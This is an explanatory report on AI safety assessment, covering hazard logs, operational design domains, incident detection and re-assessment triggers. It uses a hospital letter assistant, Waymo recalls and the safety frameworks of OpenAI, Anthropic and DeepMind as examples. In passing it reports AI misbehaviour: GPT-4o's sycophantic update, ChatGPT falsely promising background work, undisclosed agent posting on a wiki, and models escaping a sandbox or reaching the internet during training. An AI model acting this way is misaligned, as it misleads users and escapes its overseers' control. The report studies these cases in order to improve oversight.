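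To detect such changes, they plan to record every result from Paige next to the pathologist's decision, with the reasons for any disagreement. They also plan to count each hazard separately, watch for changes in the incoming images, and hold regular audits. The safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe in its particular setting, was incomplete because its most basic claims still needed evidence from the hospitals and the wider evaluation.

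### School buses and a flooded road

Waymo's driverless taxis show how hard it can be to tell a change of setting from a change to the system. In the autumn of 2025, they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo had begun public service that year. Texas requires drivers to stop while a bus is loading or unloading children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

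Waymo blamed a software update, though the new cities were also an obvious possible cause. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December, the cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

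On this account, the hazard came from a change to the system and could have appeared in any city. But the school year had also just begun, so the cars were probably meeting more school buses around the time the software changed. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. That count starts before the August release but doesn't show when each violation occurred.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked whether the cars' approach to school buses varied by location, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus. The number of encounters is needed to compare rates between cities.

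Violations continued after the update, and at least one had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped correctly, then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The bus had cameras to film passing vehicles, so a cluster of reports from one city may partly reflect better detection.

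In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Either the update didn't fully correct the fault or there were other causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The same article lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, which can't be compared directly with Waymo's 12 citations because those cover only one fault over about seven weeks.

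A flood in San Antonio is an example of a setting exposing an existing weakness. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected water across a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). The car was empty and nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and systems dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before the flood. That day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive as an interim remedy.

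### The operational design domain

The restriction narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which their designers intend them to work. NHTSA's definition includes weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features. A safety assessment holds only within the stated conditions. Tests on motorways in clear weather, for example, don't establish that a car is safe on city streets or in snow.

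An operational design domain is useful only if someone can tell when the system is about to leave it and can stop the system in time. Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district had proposed a similar limit, under which Waymo would stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

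Drawing a boundary doesn't make everything inside it safe. Waymo excluded more flood-prone conditions only after the water had carried a car away.

Khlaaf proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, including those that handle text and images. She replaces roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as race, and assets such as data or money. Assessors consider how these interact. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier has too few suitable images in its training data, and the hazard arises when someone uses it on a patient with darker skin. Her entry for this hazard lists health as the application, race as the protected characteristic, and a higher risk of missed cancers as the effect.

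She also asks what any human in the loop is supposed to do. The person might be there to correct errors, to take responsibility or to slow the process down. A hospital that says only that "a doctor reviews the letter" hasn't specified which of these the doctor is there to do, so it can't test whether the review works.

Khlaaf's proposal is a position paper with example entries, and she doesn't report testing the method on a working system. A full analysis could also become unmanageable. Her lists contain eight kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of assets, which makes 1,064 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers the parts of the system.

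A hospital could start with a few limits that it can check. For the letter assistant, they might look like this:

| Condition | How the hospital checks it | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is an adult on one of two named wards | Age and ward in the patient's record | The software refuses to produce a draft |
| The model can read all the notes at once | The software measures their length | A doctor writes the letter |
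| The model can write drafts but can't send them | Staff review its permissions every month | The hospital switches it off |
| The doctor reads each draft before signing | Spot checks with known errors | The hospital pauses the trial |

The last condition is the hardest to check, because a doctor can sign a letter without reading it. Spot checks measure the doctors' attention only occasionally, and the errors must never reach a real patient's letter.

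### Can a general-purpose assistant have one?

A chatbot that is open to the public has no comparable boundary. Someone might ask it to improve a job application and then describe chest pain in the next message. The developer can't list all the uses in advance and often can't tell whether a question comes from a nurse or a frightened parent. AI companies already sell general models, but Khlaaf agrees that without an operational design domain (ODD), these models have too many possible uses for anyone to evaluate their risks properly. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general.

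A developer could restrict a model's uses, for example by refusing requests for medical doses or prohibiting customers from using the model to make decisions about patients. Restrictions that the software enforces can block such uses, but prohibitions in the terms of service are weaker because customers may ignore or never read them. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have been uneven in adopting documents that state a model's intended uses and limits, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

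Stating an intended use does little to prevent deliberate misuse. Describing an assistant as a tool for office work will not deter someone seeking its help with a weapon, so the developer still has to test for dangerous capabilities across all the uses it can foresee.

Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each application. This works well for the hospital, which can describe its users and their work, but less well for a public chatbot, because each user chooses the application and nobody will assess every conversation in advance. The developer could still assess common uses separately, such as health advice and coding, and give each its own tests and limits. Ziosi and colleagues describe the related "use-case profiles" from the US standards agency NIST, which adapt general guidance to sectors such as finance and healthcare. Assessing common uses would still only partly cover rarer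 uses and conversations that span categories.

Another answer is to give deployers, the organisations that put a model into use, duties of their own. The health service in England already requires a safety case under clinical safety standards such as DCB0160. Jia and colleagues propose that regulators add a second approval stage for the specific place where a medical system will operate. This gives the work to the organisations that have the information, but many of them may lack the staff to do it. The hospital that linked each result to the right patient could rely on its own IT specialists, but a small clinic might have none.

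A general-purpose assistant can have an operational design domain (ODD) once someone builds it into a product with known users and enforceable limits. If anyone can use it for anything, it can have at best a collection of partial ODDs.

### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

It makes sense to divide duties according to what each side can see and change. The developer can test the model's capabilities, describe the test conditions and warn customers before an update. It should also explain how the model tends to fail. For example, Paige sometimes marks too much tissue when pieces of a biopsy lie close together on a slide, which can make a tumour look longer than it is. A pathologist who knows this can measure tumours on such slides more carefully.

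The deployer should map the workflow, decide who may use the system, limit its permissions and test it on local cases. The deployer also has to watch how its staff use the system's outputs, because the developer can't see whether a doctor has stopped reading the drafts. If the deployer fine-tunes the model, it also takes on some of the developer's work, because the original tests no longer describe the model it is using.

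Duties are hardest to assign where systems connect. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list a system's dependencies or establish who is responsible where they meet, and warn that this creates blind spots. At the prostate trusts, getting enough access to other suppliers' software was one of the main difficulties. A deployer can reduce this problem by naming an owner for each connection before the release starts and requiring suppliers to tell that person when their side changes. For the letter assistant, these connections would include the link to the pharmacy's records and the route by which letters reach family doctors' software.

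## Detecting and classifying emerging hazards

Suppose a family doctor phones the hospital to say that a letter left out her patient's penicillin allergy. The omission might be a single slip or part of a fault affecting hundreds of letters, and the person who answers the phone can't tell which.

### From a phone call to a log entry

The person who takes the call should write down what the doctor said and save the letter, the draft, the patient's notes and the model's version number. Without a saved copy of the notes, nobody will be able to reproduce the error if someone corrects them that afternoon. The team can then compare the draft with the signed letter. If the draft included the allergy, the model didn't cause the omission. If it didn't, the team should run the same notes through the model several times, because the error may appear only in some drafts.

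To keep the patient safe, the hospital should send a corrected letter the same day, without waiting for that investigation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new AI laws, describes a similar order of work. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams, then investigate its root cause, scope and impact. At the hospital, somebody has to establish the scope by searching the earlier letters for the same omission, because the number of unreported cases can't be worked out from one report. Staff on a busy ward will be tempted to skip this step.

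The team should keep an error report even if nobody can reproduce the error, because three unexplained calls about the same ward may reveal a pattern.

### What each source misses

Few signals arrive as conveniently as a phone call from a doctor, and each source has its own gaps.

| Source | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Errors that annoy or hurt the user | Errors that users don't notice, bad answers that they like, and harm to other people |
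| Usage analysis | Patterns across many conversations | Harm that happens after the conversation ends |
| Staff reports | Near misses and odd behaviour that nobody has named yet | Problems outside the staff's own work, or that they are afraid to report |
| Outside researchers | Problems that the developer overlooked or kept quiet about | Anything that leaves no public trace |
| Misuse investigations | Organised, deliberate abuse | Careful attackers and ordinary mistakes |
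| Incident databases | Kinds of harm that have occurred elsewhere | Unreported harm, and how often anything happens |

Users' conversations are a developer's richest source of evidence about new hazards, but reading them invades people's privacy. One compromise is to have a model summarise each conversation without names, group similar summaries, and show staff only the larger groups. This protects individuals but also hides hazards that are still rare. If staff see only groups of at least 50 conversations, they will miss a new hazard that has appeared in 20.

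*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for failures that it has no test for. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change, and group the failures by theme. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, in conversations where the user's mood got worse.

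In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The fault became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained of losing everything. In another case, ChatGPT kept responding for hours that it would finish a task in the background, which it could not do.

More capable judges were better at this work, with GPT-5 ahead of two older models. But Sheahan measured their accuracy on a set with more bad behaviour than real traffic, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the results in ordinary use. The method also depends mainly on people becoming unhappy, so it may miss cases where a model flatters someone into a bad decision and the user is pleased with the conversation.

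Outside researchers can find incidents that a company hasn't disclosed. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Outsiders would have had no such history if the agents had written to a private server.

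Misuse investigators look for people who abuse a model, so it can be unclear which of two teams should handle a case that also involves the model's own behavior. One of Sheahan's examples was a request to polish a message begging for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned the user against asking for money, but it wrote the message anyway. OpenAI would treat any deception as misuse by the user, but the model's inconsistency should also be logged.

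### Why incident databases can't give rates

A voluntary incident database collects whatever people choose to submit. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = amount of use × rate of harm × share of harms that people report

The database contains only the number of reports. Suppose assistant A has 10 million conversations and harms someone in 1 of every 100,000, while assistant B has 1 million conversations and harms someone in 1 of every 10,000. Each causes about 100 harms. If people report 30% of A's harms and 10% of B's, the database will contain 30 reports about A and 10 about B, although B is ten times as dangerous per conversation.

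Even with a count of conversations from each developer, the share of harms that people report would still be unknown. That share can also change quickly. A newspaper story about one kind of failure may prompt people to report similar ones, so the number of reports rises while the rate of failure stays the same. Developers' disclosures have the same limitation if they choose which cases to publish. OpenAI released six examples of unexpected behaviour during training and testing, and warned that they don't necessarily reflect how often it occurs, according to *أوبن إيه آي تتعهد بكشف انحرافات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI.

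The hospital could estimate a rate by checking a random sample of letters, whether or not anyone has complained about them. An incident database is more useful for adding hazards to the log. A single credible report from another hospital is enough reason to check whether the same thing could happen at this one.

### Four explanations for a signal

After confirming an error, the team needs to work out why the log didn't prepare them for it. The four explanations below are suggestions and don't come from a published standard.

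A hazard may already be in the log with its frequency underestimated. The hospital estimated that the assistant and the checking doctor together would miss an allergy in 1 letter in 20,000. Suppose an audit of the first 10,000 letters finds three omissions. If the estimate were right, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of finding three or more, so the estimate is probably too low. The team should replace it with the observed rate, about 1 in 3,300, and recalculate the expected harm in the next stage. For 100,000 letters, the expected number of omissions rises from 5 to 30. The score in the log stays at 20 because the likelihood rating was already at its maximum.

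A failed control calls for different work. Suppose the hospital's software for comparing each letter with the recorded allergies doesn't recognise a brand name and lets an omission through. The model may be making no more mistakes than before. The team should repair the software, test it on other brand names and recheck letters the software has already passed. The team should also find every other log entry that relies on this software, because the residual risk recorded there may be wrong too.

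A change of context can create a hazard even when the letter is correct. Suppose the hospital starts showing letters to patients in an app. One letter advises the family doctor to consider stopping a blood thinner after a scan, and the patient reads it and stops taking the drug at once. The team needs a new entry and a new analysis of who reads the letters, because retraining the model to be more accurate wouldn't help. It might withhold letters from the app until the analysis is finished. It should also review older entries that assumed only doctors would read the letters.

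The hazard may also be an old one that nobody looked for, such as the confusion of two similarly named drugs discovered when a new ward joined the trial. The team should add an entry for it, search the old letters for the same confusion, and work out why the original search missed it. If neither drug appeared in the test records, others were probably missing too, so the team should test every pair of similarly named drugs that the hospital prescribes.

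The team can tell a new hazard from an old one by recreating the earlier conditions. If the model also confuses the drugs when it reads notes from the first ward, the flaw existed before the trial expanded. If a model update seems to be responsible, the team can test both versions on the same notes, and may be able to return to the old version. More than one explanation can apply, in which case the team has to address each of them.

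### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers have a related scheme in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle has no fault but its design can't handle the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. Hazards caused by faults, such as a broken wire, fall under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

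| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Change the design or restrict its use, then test again | Search through varied driving, simulation and reports from cars in use |
| **Not hazardous** | Confirm by testing that the car copes | Nothing to repair, though nobody knows that yet |

The aim is to shrink the groups of known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. When a developer discovers an emerging hazard, the scenario moves from the unknown group to the known group. If a design change then works, the scenario is no longer hazardous.

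Under this scheme, the confusion between the two drugs was an unknown hazardous scenario until the new ward joined. The underestimated allergy omissions don't fit as neatly, because the scenario was known and hazardous both before and after the audit. The classification of the brand name case depends on how finely the team describes its scenarios, because the team knew that allergies could be missed but not that they could be missed in this way. The ISO classes are therefore more useful for planning a search than for deciding what to do with a report.

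ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks, which AI developers have to consider. Carmakers also have some idea of which scenarios to search because a car's operating conditions are bounded, while a public chatbot's are not.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The release finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

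OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained the training and testing in much more detail. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

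To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI has it write answers, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

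OpenAI's automated tests of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good. In an A/B test against the old version, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not included it in the launch tests. It chose to rely on the users' reaction and released the update.

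A larger A/B test might not have changed that decision. The test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences, which flattery can improve, so adding more users could have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

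Several of the four explanations apply here. The new training mixture had weakened the main reward signal, which acted as a control. The launch process had never included a test for the hazard, even though researchers had discussed it. The context had also changed, because many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and flattery can do more harm to someone in distress than to someone with a trivial question. Restoring the old version dealt with the weakened control, but not with the missing test or the new uses.

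OpenAI promised new launch rules:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before its launch.
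- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Before this, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on malicious users. Allowing qualitative evidence to block a launch is the most valuable change, because the testers' unease would have carried some weight in April. It will also be hard to apply, because OpenAI didn't say how much unease is enough, and experienced testers will probably dislike something about almost every new model.

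### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

At the time of the April update, OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT), but their work wasn't part of the launch process either. For an update on 3 October 2025, the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It created separate test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, and compared the new model with the 15 August version. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added both to the baseline tests in its safety review before deployment.

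OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about distress in general. A percentage reduction doesn't show how common such responses were, and neither do the test-set scores. OpenAI explains in its card for GPT-5.5 Instant that it built these tests around difficult cases, so their error rates don't represent average traffic.

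The replay study by Williams and colleagues gives rates for real use. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance occurred at a rate of 32.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, about two and a half times the rate with GPT-5.2. Emotional reliance was already part of the baseline tests by then, so testing for a hazard evidently doesn't guarantee that it will become rarer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 also estimates the proportion of all the model's outputs that break OpenAI's policies, before other safeguards act on them. Such estimates are better than test scores for comparing successive releases.

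Even an accurate violation rate covers only what the graders define as a violation. The AI commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health tests measure whether a reply broke the rules rather than whether it helped or harmed the user. The objection is serious for emotional reliance, which may develop over months of replies that each look harmless. A developer would have to follow willing users over time to detect such reliance.

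### Tracked categories, research categories and persuasion

Emotional reliance has a standard test, but it isn't among the categories in OpenAI's main framework for severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if its risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable way for frontier AI to cause the harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests can closely track the capability that leads to it.
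3. **Severe.** It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new.** People couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly prevent it once it has begun.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures these capabilities before each deployment the framework covers and prepares safeguards for models that cross a threshold. Emotional reliance would probably fail the framework's criterion that a tracked harm be immediate or irremediable, because it develops slowly and a developer can change the model in the meantime.

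OpenAI's Research Categories are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria for Tracked Categories. They include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in tests), undermining safeguards, acting for long periods without human direction, and surviving and replicating independently. OpenAI works on threat models and tests for these capabilities and may track them later.

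OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities in a research category partly because the most important information about them is classified, which prevents the company from studying them fully. Its categories therefore reflect what it can measure as well as how much harm it fears, so a capability in a research category isn't necessarily less dangerous than one outside it.

A company can also identify a hazard but misjudge when it will need to control it. OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes or monitoring. A model later escaped its sandbox in the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

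The 2025 revision also removed persuasion as a category. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argued that persuasion should be at least a research category.

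OpenAI has a reasonable case for relying on monitoring, because the effect of a propaganda campaign depends on its audience and on how people spread it, which a test of the model alone can't reproduce. But monitoring begins only once people have access, and OpenAI can't track what happens to a message after someone copies it elsewhere. OpenAI could have kept monitoring and also made persuasion a research category, which would have committed the company to developing better tests.

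Part of the subject returned in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets a lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework defines three risk tiers for every other category but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. In October 2026, OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, and acknowledged that current models don't yet fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

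OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* didn't replace it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems under development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing version on 1 September to classify the Astra model's cyber capabilities as Critical, the higher of its two levels. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by mid-November, though by then it had introduced safety cases and stricter requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

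## When an assessment must be reopened

A hazard log describes a system as it was when last checked. Before the release starts, the hospital should agree on rules for when to check it again, because staff on a busy ward can easily find reasons to put off a re-assessment. A re-assessment trigger is a date, change or event that obliges the owner to reopen the assessment.

### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review is most useful when nothing seems to have happened. If doctors gradually stop reading the drafts, nobody will report it, and no software update will coincide with the change. A review that includes a spot check using drafts with known errors would reveal it.

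With six-monthly reviews, a fault can appear the day after one review and last until the next. The harm it does depends on how many letters the hospital sends in that time. At 1,000 letters a week, the hospital sends 26,000 between reviews, and at the estimated rate of 1 missing allergy in 20,000 letters, about one of those letters will omit an allergy. A group of hospitals sending ten times as many letters would have about 13 such omissions. The hospital could instead hold a review every six months or every 25,000 letters, whichever comes first.

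Deadlines can also lead to rushed work. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is fair, but the longer interval means a new risk can go unexamined for twice as long.

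The end of a release stage is another good time for a review, because the evidence is fresh and there are still few users. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* advises re-assessing after alpha and beta releases. Once a service is live, it recommends stress tests and continuous monitoring of technical performance. It leaves the timing to each department ("as required"), so a department that wants a firm rule has to write its own.

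### Changes to the system or its setting

A new model version, tool or user group should also reopen the assessment, as should adding or removing a safeguard. Such changes are the easiest trigger to act on because the hospital can often finish the reassessment before they take effect.

This works only if the right person hears about the change, and a developer or a family doctor's practice may change its software without telling the hospital. Some changes also have nobody behind them who could give notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites new attack methods and better scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). Either can make a safeguard inadequate even when the model stays the same.

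Somebody also has to decide whether a change is big enough to matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can't detect such an increase without testing for it, so this trigger depends on running at least some quick tests on every update. The hospital could likewise test each new version on the same 500 old records, however minor the developer says the update is.

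Small changes can add up to a large one, as they did in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic, so the hospital should also limit how many updates it accepts before the next full assessment.

### Incidents, near misses and findings

An event can reveal a hazard that nobody thought of, but only if someone notices and reports it, and by then the harm may already have happened.

An assessment may have to be reopened because of new evidence about a model's capabilities, even if there has been no accident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

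For rare, severe harms, a single credible report should be enough to reopen an assessment. For more common errors, the hospital has to choose how many must be found to reopen it. Suppose the hospital audits 10,000 letters. If its estimate of 1 missing allergy in 20,000 letters is right, it should find 0.5 omissions on average. The table shows how often each possible trigger would reopen the assessment.

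| Omissions needed to reopen | True rate 1 in 20,000 (estimate is right) | True rate 1 in 5,000 | True rate 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 32% | 88% |

If the hospital waited for three omissions before reopening the assessment, it would almost never conduct a needless review, but it would miss a fourfold increase in the error rate about two times in three. A missing allergy can kill, so I expect most hospitals would prefer the false alarms and reopen the assessment after one omission.

 

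Near misses give an earlier warning because there are more of them. Suppose the model leaves an allergy out of 1 draft in 4,000 and the doctors catch four out of five omissions. In 10,000 letters, they would catch an average of 2 omissions and miss 0.5. But if the number of near misses falls, the model may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped catching its mistakes, in which case more bad letters are going out.

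### Working through a re-assessment

Suppose the hospital is about to extend the letter assistant from one ward to every ward when the developer tells it that the model behind the assistant will be retired in six weeks and replaced with a newer one.

Someone has to decide immediately whether to stop, continue, or continue without expanding. The old model still works, so the hospital keeps using it on the first ward and postpones the expansion. Stopping completely makes more sense when the harm could be severe and nobody can rely on the existing controls. IT之家 reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network configuration to reach the internet, and that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Stopping can also do harm. In the earlier example, doctors writing letters without the assistant omitted an allergy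 twice as often as doctors using it.

Next, the team rechecks the assumptions in each log entry that the new model could affect. The missing-allergy entry is based on a rate of 1 uncaught omission in 20,000 letters, because the old model made an error in 1 letter in 4,000 and doctors missed one error in five. Tests on a large set of old records suggest that the new model makes half as many errors, 1 in 8,000, but spot checks show that doctors now miss three in five. The combined rate is therefore about 1 in 13,000, which is worse than the rate in the log even though the model has improved. A team that tested only the model would have missed this and approved the change.

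The team then rescores the hazard for the next stage. With 10,000 letters, the chance of at least one omission rises from 39% to 53%, which raises the likelihood score from 3 to 4 and the total from 12 to 16. The team shouldn't carry over an old version's rating to a new one without reassessing it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical, but had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only High. New evidence can also change a rating. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical only after running more evaluations.

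The higher score is a reason to revise the controls. If the planned software check against the recorded allergies cuts omissions tenfold, as the hospital estimated, the chance of at least one omission falls to about 7% and the total to 8. The team has to test that estimate with the new model and should ask whether doctors will read even less carefully once they know that software is checking too. Controls also cost money, and Constantin reports a computing overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

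The team should record the trigger, the tests, the old and new scores, and anything it decided not to examine. It should also record the triggers it dismissed, because five dismissed updates in a row may together justify a full assessment even if none did individually.

Finally, the clinical director, who is responsible for the remaining risk, decides whether to accept it. The software manager shouldn't make this decision, because a delay would disrupt the manager's project. The approval should specify the model version, the wards and the number of letters it covers, so that anyone can tell when it no longer applies.

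### What three laboratories have committed to

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies mainly on a schedule to determine when an assessment must be reopened. Google DeepMind relies on capability levels, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025; updated April 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company is rewriting, relies mostly on changes as the trigger.

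| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reopens an assessment | A regular Risk Report; a significantly more capable public model; an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A model reaching a Critical Capability Level | A new frontier model; a much more capable agent; a significant change in deployment conditions; an unexpectedly large gain from an update; evidence of failing safeguards |
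| How soon | Every 3–6 months; at public deployment; within 30 days of identifying the internal risk | Before an external launch, and for advanced AI-research capabilities also for large-scale internal use | Before deployment; no fixed deadline for failing safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The announcement doesn't name a decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

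Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, and describe their capabilities, safeguards and remaining risks. Each report must also revisit any decision to use such a model internally that was made since the previous report, and discuss whether the decision still looks reasonable given new information. This is valuable because organisations rarely reconsider decisions that seem to have turned out well.

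Between Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis only for more capable or riskier models, so a serious incident with an existing model doesn't by itself require one. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally not until the next Risk Report, which could be months away. The 30-day limit for an internal model begins only when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, and employees could have been using it for some time by then.

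Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it. This makes it harder for executives to use competitors' behaviour as an excuse.

OpenAI's list of changes is broader. Letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding a significant feature can each require a new assessment if the old reports no longer apply. OpenAI also treats any one-off capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to use it. The framework itself has an annual review, but it sets no regular interval for re-assessing a model already in use.

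If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it promises to check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards, and there is a fast track for urgent risks. But the group can't block a decision. The company's leaders may decide without it, and the board can reverse their decisions.

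OpenAI now also requires a safety review between release stages. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing a framework for this at the time.

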